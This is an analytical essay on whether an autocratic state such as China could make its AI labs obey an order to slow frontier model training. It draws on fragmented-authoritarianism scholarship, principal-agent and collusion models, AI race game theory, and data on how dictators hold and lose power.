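# Internal rivalry in autocratic states and whether an order to slow AI work would be obeyed

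## The argument from a single ruler, and the bodies beneath him

An autocracy is a state in which one person or a small group holds power without having to win a free election. Companies and governments that compete to build more capable AI have many reasons to hurry. Some writers on artificial intelligence, picturing an autocracy as a chain of command under a single ruler, hope that a ruler with no competitor at home would be free to wait and could make everyone under him wait too.

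China is the case that matters most, because its labs (the companies and institutes that train large general-purpose AI models) have come so close to the American ones. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the leading American model only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026. American officials already rely on the assumption that Beijing would not pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks that the Center for American Progress quoted. Bessent was talking about whether China would be willing to pause. People much less often discuss the separate question of whether a Chinese leader who did want to pause could get his own country to do it.

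An order to slow down, in what follows, means a central instruction to stop, cap or delay the training of more capable AI models. Orders about what a model may say, when a company may release it or whether it may go abroad are different things, and governments give them far more often. Spelled out, the argument from a single ruler needs four premises:

1. The ruler has no rival who would profit if he slowed AI work.
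2. He can therefore order a slowdown at little political cost to himself.
3. The order reaches everyone who trains models.
4. Those people obey, or the state catches them.

If all four hold, the ruler can slow AI work whenever he chooses. The argument leaves open whether he will choose to.

### Why an order might work

In a country with independent courts, a government that wants a company to stop training a model must find or pass a law that allows it to intervene, and then face the company's lawyers. A government that stands above the courts can close the company overnight, jail its managers and look for legal grounds afterwards. Managers know this, so the state may seldom need to do it. The argument is stronger than it first looks because it doesn't depend on the ruler being wise or kind. It holds even if he cares only about keeping power, provided he thinks AI might take it from him.

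Several writers have made roughly this argument. An early example, Nonzero's newsletter piece *Fear not the Chinese bots*, held that an especially authoritarian government is especially averse to turbulence, and so likely to be careful with a technology that could cause a great deal of it. The piece relied on the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who had found new Chinese AI rules far more restrictive than anything under discussion in America or Europe. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the reporter Lily Kuo wrote that if an AI escaped control, Beijing might shut it down, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible.

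The fullest statement of this argument comes from Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, in an interview that Patel published as *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih said that China's top leaders once debated as formal equals and occasionally overruled the Party's general secretary. Xi Jinping has moved most decisions into small groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody argues. An official who stalls on something Xi wants risks being purged. Shih also paraphrased a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the senior leader who oversees science and technology, as a warning against going all out on AI before China knows where the brakes are. He was "all but certain" that somebody at the headquarters of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese labs, has the power to pull the plug, because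 every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power.

This is informed testimony, and it supports the first two premises well but the others less so. Shih inferred from what internet companies do that DeepSeek has such a team. When Patel asked what would make the team act, Shih's example was a flood of content about Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, which a censor can see. Switching off a public service is also quite different from stopping a training run, which happens inside a data centre, where the public sees nothing of it until the company releases a model.

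Shih's explanation of why the Party wants brakes on AI raises another difficulty. He said the Party fears that somebody outside China, or even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power, while the argument assumes that Xi has no rivals. The two may be consistent, if Xi has no rival today and means to keep it that way. But a ruler with that fear could also decide that he would be safest owning the most powerful system himself, and Shih said in the same conversation that Xi wants to win the technological competition with the United States.

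### Safe on the throne and still disobeyed

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two kinds of rivalry as one. Rivalry for power is competition to replace or constrain the ruler, and it determines whether he dares to order a slowdown and how much the order hurts him politically. Rivalry beneath the ruler is competition among his subordinates for money, rank, markets or favour, and it determines whether the order reaches the people who must carry it out unchanged and whether anyone follows it. A ruler can abolish the first kind without reducing the second. He may even encourage rivalry among his subordinates, since it leaves them less time to challenge him.

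An invented case shows how a ruler without rivals can still be disobeyed. Suppose a ruler has outlived or jailed every rival, and orders that no company may start a training run above a certain size for one year. One provincial governor has borrowed heavily to build a data centre, and a single company rents most of it. The company's manager records his next run, which is over the limit, as several smaller weather-forecasting jobs. The governor's inspectors could discover this fairly easily, but they prefer not to, because the rent pays off the loan, the governor hopes for promotion, and everyone suspects that the next province is doing the same. They report full compliance to the capital. The governor wants good growth figures because he wants to please the ruler, and nobody involved is plotting anything.

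Economists and political scientists analyse such cases in terms of a principal, who gives an order, and an agent, who must carry it out but may have other interests and better information. Both conditions matter, because if the governor wanted what the ruler wants, his better information would do no harm, and if the ruler could see into the data centre, the governor's private wishes would hardly count. Real states contain chains of these relationships. The Party leadership is principal to a province, the province to a company, and the company's managers to its engineers. An order can be changed or lost at every step, and so can the report that comes back up.

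A principal can watch his agents more closely, raise the rewards and penalties, or find agents who share his aims. Mao Zedong relied heavily on shared aims. Kenneth Lieberthal observed in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, that Mao's government used massive indoctrination to win compliance that it lacked the information to enforce. The power to jail people overnight makes the penalty severe but does not by itself make discovery likely, and a manager deciding whether to cheat will weigh both. In its strongest form, then, the argument gives good reason to think an autocrat can punish cheating severely, but little reason to think he would detect it, since he depends on reports from the people he would have to punish.

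### Fragmented authoritarianism

The best-known account of how badly orders go astray in China dates from the 1980s, when economic reforms gave foreign scholars unusual access to the country's officials. In *Policy making in China*, Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988) used that access to study energy policy, examining the planning commissions and the ministries of petroleum, coal, and water resources and electric power, among other bodies. They argued that ministries and localities make Chinese policy by bargaining among themselves, and that none of them can command the others, a thesis known as fragmented authoritarianism.

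Lieberthal restated the thesis four years later, placing the fragmentation "below the very peak" of the system, so the thesis does not imply that the top leader is weak. Fragmentation arises because China gives each official body a rank and a field of work. A project of any size crosses several fields, so it needs the consent of bodies that have no authority over one another. Each can in effect veto the others, and they reach agreement by trading resources. The reforms then loosened the system further. Localities gained money from outside the central budget and could spend it on their own preferences. Leaders became less ready to purge or demote officials for backing a proposal that lost, so officials argued more boldly. Beijing also encouraged many units to support themselves financially, which gave them financial interests to protect.

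Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that policy made at the centre becomes "increasingly malleable" to the aims of the agencies and regions that have to enforce it, until their interests are part of the policy itself. Mertha's new claim was that outsiders had learned to shape policy in the same way. The main cases were disputes over dams, studied through about 80 interviews in Beijing and three south-western provinces. In one, supporters had presented the dam as development of China's poor west, an issue on which the Cultural Relics Bureau had no standing to object. Opponents recast the dispute as the defence of a 2,000-year-old irrigation system nearby, which allowed the bureau to join them with the backing of the Ministry of Culture.

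In the dam cases, fragmentation gave people ways to obstruct a project, which would help someone who wants to slow AI. This complicates matters for sceptics who might cite this literature. Any body that controls the land, electricity, chips or credit for a new data centre can hold it up, but a lab whose data centre is already running needs no further approval to carry on. So the thesis seems to predict that China would be slow to start a vast AI project that needs many agencies, and would also find it hard to stop many smaller projects that need few.

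Lieberthal's thesis dates from the 1980s, and he acknowledged the limits of its evidence. He sorted the Chinese state into six clusters of bodies (economic, propaganda and education, personnel, civilian security, military, and the Party's territorial committees), but the evidence came overwhelmingly from the economic cluster, and nobody had systematically interviewed officials at the rank of minister or above. He also denied that the leaders were helpless. Some of the conditions he described have since changed, and Xi has moved much authority back to the centre, but specialists have not gone back to describing the state as a single chain of command. In an interview with Patrick Body for the business-school magazine CKGSB Knowledge, scholars of the Chinese state said that the centre does not "simply instruct" lower agencies. They described a massive gap between how China specialists write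 about the country's internal politics and how scholars of international relations imagine them. The argument from a single ruler relies mostly on what the international relations scholars imagine.

### The Chinese bodies and what each wants from AI

According to Shih, the Party leadership (Xi, the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee) wants to beat the United States and stay ready to slow down. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wants models that stay within the censors' limits, and protecting censorship was the first purpose of China's binding AI rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, wants investment in data centres and the power to run them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants strong domestic producers, and its experts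 tell state banks which firms have real technology. The commerce ministry wants to keep the best technology from leaving the country. The Ministry of State Security wants to protect the regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the minister had published an essay listing six dangers of AI, including one to the security of the political system. Provinces want growth and new industry, and they borrow to pay for science parks and to back start-ups. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party and which Lieberthal called "virtually a separate state", wants civilian technology that it can turn to military use. The main labs, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, want customers and compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs models. Lawfare noted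 that the labs' leaders concentrate on building tools and leave it to others to advise Beijing on what AI will do to society.

Almost nothing on that list is a wish for slower training. The CAC and the security ministry come closest, but they fear subversion, which a lab can guard against while training increasingly large models.

### No order to observe

No autocracy is known to have ordered its AI developers to slow down for safety, and in July 2026 Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to restrain itself, and China's commerce ministry dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). That reply is weaker evidence of opposition to a slowdown than it sounds, because the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips, and any Chinese ministry would have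 rejected the package. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI but was not speaking for the government, said "Development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Some events could be mistaken for an order to slow AI work. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The commerce ministry later proposed export controls on some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size. Both measures concern where a model may go. Alibaba had announced plans for models of 5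 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributed these problems to American chip rules and to American labs' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Anyone looking for signs of a secret order in Chinese release dates would first need to account for these causes.

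China's existing AI rules are some evidence of whether labs would obey an order to slow down, but weaker evidence than Klein hoped. Companies must vet their training data and submit models for review before release. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that they largely caught up with the United States over the same four years they worked under these requirements. So Chinese labs can tolerate heavy regulation. But the rules have never required them to give up what they most want, a better model, and the state reviews models before release, when training is already over.

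That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence, of uneven quality. Researchers can use formal models to work out when a subordinate would find it worthwhile to obey, but not whether China meets those conditions. Statistics on how autocrats hold and lose power are relevant to the ruler's freedom to give the order, but hardly to what happens to it afterwards. Archives show how rival weapons and research bodies behaved under past dictators, but only in a handful of cases, and mostly inside the state, whereas today's leading labs are companies. Researchers have measured how far Chinese local officials comply with central orders on other subjects, some of them much easier to inspect than a training run. Observers of the Chinese AI sector can say who would gain by cheating. The record of Beijing's earlier orders to technology companies, including the crackdown of the early 2020s, concerns some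 of the same firms but different demands. Specialists can address the question directly, but their evidence is the hardest for an outsider to check.

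## Formal models of obedience to an order to slow down

Once the ruler has given the order, every lab must decide whether to obey it, and a sensible manager will first ask what the other labs are going to do. Economists analyse such decisions with game theory. They look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can last for years even if it is bad for everyone in it.

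### A lab's choice between obeying and cheating

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Let G be what a lab gains if it cheats while the other labs obey, and L what it loses if it obeys while the others cheat. Inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability p, and the lab then incurs a penalty F, which combines fines, closure and prison terms in the same units as G and L. If every lab obeys, each lab's payoff is zero. If every lab cheats, none gets ahead, so each lab's expected payoff is −pF.

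If a lab's rivals all obey, it gets 0 by obeying and G − pF by cheating, so it will obey if pF ≥ G, and general obedience is then stable. If its rivals all cheat, it loses L by obeying and pF by cheating, so it will cheat if pF ≤ L, and general cheating is then stable.

With G = 100, L = 150 and F = 1,000, general obedience is stable once p reaches 10%, and general cheating is stable until p passes 15%. Between those values either can persist. At p = 12% the expected penalty is 120, and a lab's payoffs are these:

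| | The other labs obey | The other labs cheat |
|---|---|---|
| This lab obeys | 0 | −150 |
| This lab cheats | 100 − 120 = −20 | −120 |

So at p = 12% a lab does best to copy the others, and the outcome depends on what it believes about them. If there are only two labs, each will obey as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below (pF − G)/(L − G), which is 40% at p = 12%. At p = 14% this threshold is 80%, so a lab could think its rival was probably cheating and still obey.

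A burst of inspections that pushed p above 15% for a few months would make cheating unprofitable whatever the other labs did. Once the labs expected one another to obey, they could keep obeying after p fell back to 12%. The ruler might therefore gain lasting obedience from campaign enforcement, a short and intense drive to enforce a rule. But if general cheating began during a few months of neglect, when p was 8%, it would persist after inspectors had raised p back to 12%.

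Either outcome can persist at 12% only because L is larger than G in the example. A larger L seems plausible for companies that fear losing their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If G were larger, there would instead be a range of p in which some labs obeyed and others cheated.

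A little experimental evidence suggests that people copy their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step forward or an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more immediately. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe step just after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind also made unsafe steps more likely was weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. A manager facing prison may well take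 the penalty more seriously than a participant facing a setback in a game, but the result is still a reason to doubt that harsher penalties alone would secure obedience.

A province might shelter its labs by having local officials warn them before each inspection. If the warnings halve p from 12% to 6%, the expected penalty falls to 60. The gain from cheating is still 100, so a lab will cheat even if it is certain that all the others are obeying. To restore obedience without detecting more cheats, Beijing would have to raise F to about 1,670.

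Obedience fails in the same way if p stays at 12% and Beijing halves F, which it might do to spare its best lab. A lab that has cheated for a year may own the most capable model in the country, and a ruler who also wants to beat the United States would have a reason to fine the company lightly and keep the model. Managers can work this out before they decide whether to cheat. The autocrat's power to punish severely therefore helps him only if labs expect him to use it on a company he needs.

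The chance that at least one lab cheats also rises with the number of labs. If ten labs each cheat independently with a probability of 5%, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To get it down to 10%, Beijing would have to bring each lab's probability down to about 1%. Independence is a crude assumption, since labs that copy each other will tend to obey or cheat together, which makes a lone cheat less likely and mass cheating more likely. Nine obedient labs out of ten is a success if the ruler wants the industry as a whole to move more slowly, but it may be a complete failure if he fears that one very capable model could escape control.

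### Collusion between a province and its lab

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that a journal published the following year, gives the standard account of why a supervisor might protect the person he supervises. The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, which here would be Beijing, a province and a lab. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent. He cannot forge evidence, but he can hide it and claim that he found nothing, and the principal can't tell whether he is lying. The agent may therefore pay him to hide damaging evidence. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the agent would pay him to hide it.

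In the example above, a lab facing a penalty of 1,000 would pay a province up to 1,000 to hide the evidence. The payment could take the form of data-centre rent, taxes or jobs instead of cash. Beijing would have to offer the province more than the lab does, and also make up for what the province loses when the lab closes. Raising F therefore deters cheating but also raises what a lab will pay for silence. Beijing could reduce the reward it had to offer by punishing provinces that hide evidence, but then it would have to catch the province as well as the lab.

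In Tirole's model, the supervisor hides what he has found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. This is closer to the case of the invented governor whose inspectors preferred not to find out what the weather-forecasting jobs really were. It is also harder for the capital to punish, because the inspectors have hidden nothing and can truthfully report that they found no violations.

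*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) models a supervisor who monitors how hard an agent works. It shows that the possibility of collusion between them does not leave the principal worse off if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. A governor's assurance that his labs are complying is not hard information, but electricity records that Beijing could check for itself would come closer. Whether collusion would undermine an order to slow down therefore depends a good deal on whether a training run leaves traces that outsiders can read, a technical question outside the scope of these models.

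### What frightened subordinates report

Subordinates may also hide the truth out of fear, without striking any bargain. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship, Ronald Wintrobe (1998) pointed out that a dictator cannot use force or payment to find out whether people admire him or only say so. One of his examples is the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. The Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. The dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which gives him more reason to feel insecure.

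Wintrobe was writing about support for the ruler, but the same fear can lead officials to hide facts about production and technology. An official who expects punishment for what happens in his province has little reason to report that a lab there broke the order. He may also keep quiet if he thinks the order is unworkable. In a well-known example, Soviet factory managers concealed spare capacity from the planners.

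Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, modeled Wintrobe's idea formally and concluded that he was only partly right. In their model, a popular ruler always appears popular. An unpopular ruler is more likely to appear popular the more repressive he is, because citizens pretend to support him. The ruler and his opponents see the same signs of support and discount them using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

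The formula also applies to reports of compliance. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that a province's lab is obeying the order. If a province with a cheating lab would falsely report obedience only 10% of the time, a report of obedience raises Beijing's confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87%. If fear makes such a province falsely report obedience 90% of the time, the same report raises Beijing's confidence only from 40% to 43%.

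But Gehlbach and colleagues weigh this loss of information against a direct effect of repression, which is that a large security apparatus makes it easier for a ruler to act against threats he cannot see clearly. In their model, a very repressive ruler stops trying to work out whether the danger is real and mobilises anyway. The equivalent here would be to cut the power to every large data centre in the country without waiting to learn which labs were cheating. This is a serious point in favour of the argument from a single ruler, because an autocrat who is willing to shut everything down needs much less information than one who wants to stop only dangerous training. However, the shutdown would reduce output and punish obedient labs along with the others, which would give them less reason to obey next time.

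### Races in which nobody gives orders

How hard a ruler would have to push depends partly on how labs behave when nobody restrains them. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

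Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. With μ set at 1, so that a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by having the most skill, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
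| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk throughout the table, but in a case outside it, extra teams lower the risk. This happens when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against four others. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and μ.

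The authors thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. An autocrat can order them to merge, and can also try to reduce enmity by guaranteeing that a losing lab survives. A state that could not enforce a slowdown might therefore still weaken the pressure to cheat on one.

Later work reached different conclusions, especially about information. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck, so that a lead improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capability is less dangerous than private knowledge, except where even a small lead is close to decisive. Competitors who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, while those who learn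 that they are nearly level cut corners, and the first effect is usually larger. If that is right, a ruler who forced his labs to disclose their progress to one another would often reduce the danger, though perhaps not between labs as closely matched as China's best.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race inside a single country, where a government can encourage cooperation by taxing the technology's development and choosing what it buys. Both measures are milder than an order backed by prison. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed, even if total resources stay the same.

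Theorists disagree about whether danger alone will restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it won't, however great the danger, because a disaster that would strike everyone enters each racer's calculation in the same way and cancels out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both depends on the more advanced of the two. They find that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, greater danger makes both stop earlier. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint changes the odds of disaster. Stopping sacrifices profit and adds little safety if the rival will carry on regardless, but it adds much more if the rival is watching and will stop too.

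Rivalry still makes the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model continue for longer than they otherwise would. In one example, two firms would stop after about 1.0 units of time if they split the market evenly whatever they did. If market share depends on being ahead, they may continue until about 3.5 (calculated from the paper's formula, with the danger growing at the same rate in both cases).

### Labs that would welcome the order

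The labs have so far been reluctant to slow down, but some might be relieved by an order to do so. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

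In the enforcement game, G is then negative, so a lab that thinks its rivals have stopped does not want to continue and needs no penalty to obey. Widespread cheating can still persist if each lab expects the others to cheat, but the ruler's task becomes much easier because he mainly has to convince each lab that the others have stopped. A ruler who can set one date for all the labs and let them inspect one another can do this more easily than two rival firms can.

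Fudenberg and Koh also show that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first loses ground for too long before anyone follows. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria, much as obeying and cheating both were at 12%. Faster detection can even do harm at first, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

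Others have argued that states, too, misjudge their interests when they race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. These arguments are weaker for companies. A country that suffers a catastrophe bears most of the harm itself, but much of the harm from a company's model falls on other people, according to the International AI Safety Report. A lab whose managers don't believe in the danger also still has a positive G.

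Even a lab that does not fear AI may dislike being the only one to obey, which gives it a reason to inform on the others. Suppose there are two labs, and the obedient one discovers that its rival is cheating and loses 150 if it keeps quiet. The cheating lab gains only 100, which is too little to bribe its rival into silence, although a province that profits from the data centre may accept a small bribe. Informing on rivals therefore works against the collusion that Tirole described.

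It could also raise p considerably. In the earlier case, the provinces' warnings cut the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat to 6%. If each of nine obedient rivals also has a 1% chance of learning about the cheat and reporting it, the chance that somebody exposes it rises to about 14%, even though the inspectors are no better at catching cheats. General obedience is then stable again.

Denunciation would help much less once cheating was widespread, because a lab that reports its rival invites inspectors into its own buildings. p would then stay near 6% and the cheating would continue. Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, and often respond by sparing the first member to confess from punishment. Beijing could do the same. It would also have to deal with false accusations, since a lab can gain just as much from the closure of an innocent competitor. Verifiable evidence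 is again worth far more than a lab's word.

A ruler could reduce the temptation to cheat by reducing what a lab loses by obeying. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact that rivals can sometimes keep without outside enforcement. The rival that is behind gives up a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. Those rivals have to agree to the exchange, but an autocrat could order his leading lab to share. Such sharing lowers L in the enforcement game. With L at 100 and everything else as before, general cheating would stop being stable once p passed 10%, and at 12% general obedience would be the only stable outcome.

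### What the models take for granted

All these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for Chinese labs. In the example, a change of a few percentage points in p is enough to turn firm obedience into general cheating, and theory alone cannot establish whether the real figure is 5% or 50%. The racing models suggest whether the risk rises or falls when a ruler merges labs or publishes their progress, but their percentages are no more reliable than their assumptions.

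The models also treat each lab as a single calculating person. A real lab has founders, investors and hundreds of engineers, some of whom may leak information or keep a project alive after the founder has promised to end it. A province is no simpler, because its governor may be competing with other governors for promotion, which could lead him to expose a neighbour's cheating or to cheat as well. The models also don't allow for an ambiguous order. If the limit applies to runs "above a certain size", somebody must decide how to count a run that a lab has split into several parts. And a lab that expects the order to lapse within a year may comply with its exact terms while buying chips and preparing the next run.

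The enforcement game also leaves out the ruler. It treats F as fixed, but the ruler has to decide whether to impose it on a company whose managers and investors may have friends in the Party or the army. Whether he will risk doing so depends on how secure he is in power.

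## Statistics on how autocrats hold and lose power

Political scientists have counted how dictators lose office, and few of the dictators in those counts could safely have stopped worrying about the people around them. A review of research on power-sharing in autocracies begins, "No dictator is inherently secure in office" (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023). Some rulers seem to become secure over time, but the methods they use can make their later orders harder to carry out.

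### How dictators fall

The best-known figures come from the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), which covers dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. Some died in office, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules, but about two thirds, or roughly 300 people, lost power by non-constitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of this group, while popular uprisings removed only about one in ten. Assassins or foreign armies removed others.

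Insiders removed about 45% of the dictators in the data. People sometimes quote their share as two thirds, but that figure applies only to a subset that makes up about two thirds of the dictators. Insiders are still a much greater danger to a dictator than crowds.

The implications for China are less clear. The data include many officers who seized power in poor countries and soon lost it to other officers, whereas no military coup has removed a Chinese leader since 1949. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, lost his posts around 1980 to colleagues who outmanoeuvred him in Party meetings, and researchers compiling the data have to decide whether to count that as a constitutional exit. The data also omit plots that the security police stop in secret, so a long reign with no recorded plots may mean either that nobody tried to remove the ruler or that the police secretly stopped everyone who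 did.

### Contested and established rulers

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik argues that insiders who do well out of a regime may still risk their lives to overthrow its leader because no court can enforce their bargain with him. A dictator needs allies and promises them a share of power. He can use his position to take more than he promised, and their only real sanction is to threaten a coup. That threat might be enough if they could see everything he did, because he would know that any power grab would provoke them. But much of what he does is hidden from them.

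Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance in any year that the ruler is secretly grabbing power. Suspicious signs, such as a general's unexplained transfer, appear in 60% of the years when he is and 20% of the years when he isn't. Allies who see such a sign should put the chance of a power grab at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or 43%. If they rebel whenever that chance is above 40%, more than half of their rebellions will be against a ruler who wasn't grabbing power. They will also miss the 40% of power grabs that produce no suspicious sign.

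A ruler who gets away with enough of these grabs leaves his allies too weak to threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler "established" and calls a ruler whose allies could still remove him "contested". In the example, a ruler who needed three unnoticed grabs to become established would have a 6% chance of managing all three. This fits Svolik's data, in which the risk of a coup falls the longer a ruler has been in office.

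The first premise of the argument from a single ruler is that he has no rival who would profit from a slowdown. This can be roughly true of some autocrats, but it is not true of autocrats in general. An outsider can't tell from a country's constitution whether it holds, and even the ruler's allies often don't know how strong he is until somebody tests him.

### Measures of personal rule

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how far a ruler has escaped his colleagues' control. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz scored dictators each year on eight indicators and combined the scores into an index of personal rule. The indicators include whether the ruler personally controls appointments to high office and the security services, whether the ruling party's executive committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he has created an armed force outside the army's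 normal chain of command.

Rulers tend to gain this kind of control early, when the group that brought them to power is too divided to resist. It helps them stay in power but makes losing power more dangerous. Highly personal rulers are more likely than other dictators to end up in prison, in exile or dead.

We can't infer from a high score whether a ruler feels safe. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argued that leaders concentrate power to reduce threats from elites. They tested this by estimating the risk of a coup or revolution from information such as the leader's health, then examining how institutions changed in response. If they are right, extreme personal rule may be a symptom of fear. The index is ambiguous in the same way, because some of its indicators concern purges of officers and the creation of new armed forces,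 and either a dominant or a frightened ruler might do both.

### Counterbalancing and its cost

Counterbalancing means keeping several armed or security bodies so that none can overthrow the ruler alone. A typical counterweight is a presidential guard or a militarised police force with its own commanders. Counterbalancing works partly because soldiers in a coup want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make it look as if they have already won. A counterweight that starts shooting can destroy that impression within hours.

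Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) tested counterbalancing with data on the security forces of 110 countries over 50 years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterweights to the regular military. But counterweights did not make attempts rarer, and creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because regular officers resented losing money and status to it. Counterbalancing can also turn a short coup into a civil war, because both sides have the means to keep fighting.

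The steps a ruler takes to stay safe also worsen his information and coordination. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens compared the security services of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule. A ruler who mainly fears a coup tends to divide his services and recruit them from a narrow group. These services compete with one another and know little about the wider population. They cannot identify the few people they are looking for, so they tend to use violence against many. Taiwan's Chiang Kai-shek unified his services in the 1950s, and violence fell as their intelligence improved.

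In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), a study of North and South Vietnam and the Iran-Iraq War, Caitlin Talmadge found similar harm on the battlefield. Rulers who feared their officers promoted them for loyalty, restricted realistic training and discouraged commanders from talking to one another. Saddam Hussein's forces fought poorly under these practices, and parts of the Iraqi army improved markedly after he relaxed them late in the war.

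This research exposes a serious weakness in the argument from a single ruler, which takes the absence of rivals as given. A ruler may have kept rivals from emerging by creating several competing organisations beneath him. If he did the same with AI, he would have several organisations develop it and let none of them control the best model or all the chips. He would then have more labs to restrain, and they would be accustomed to keeping secrets from one another.

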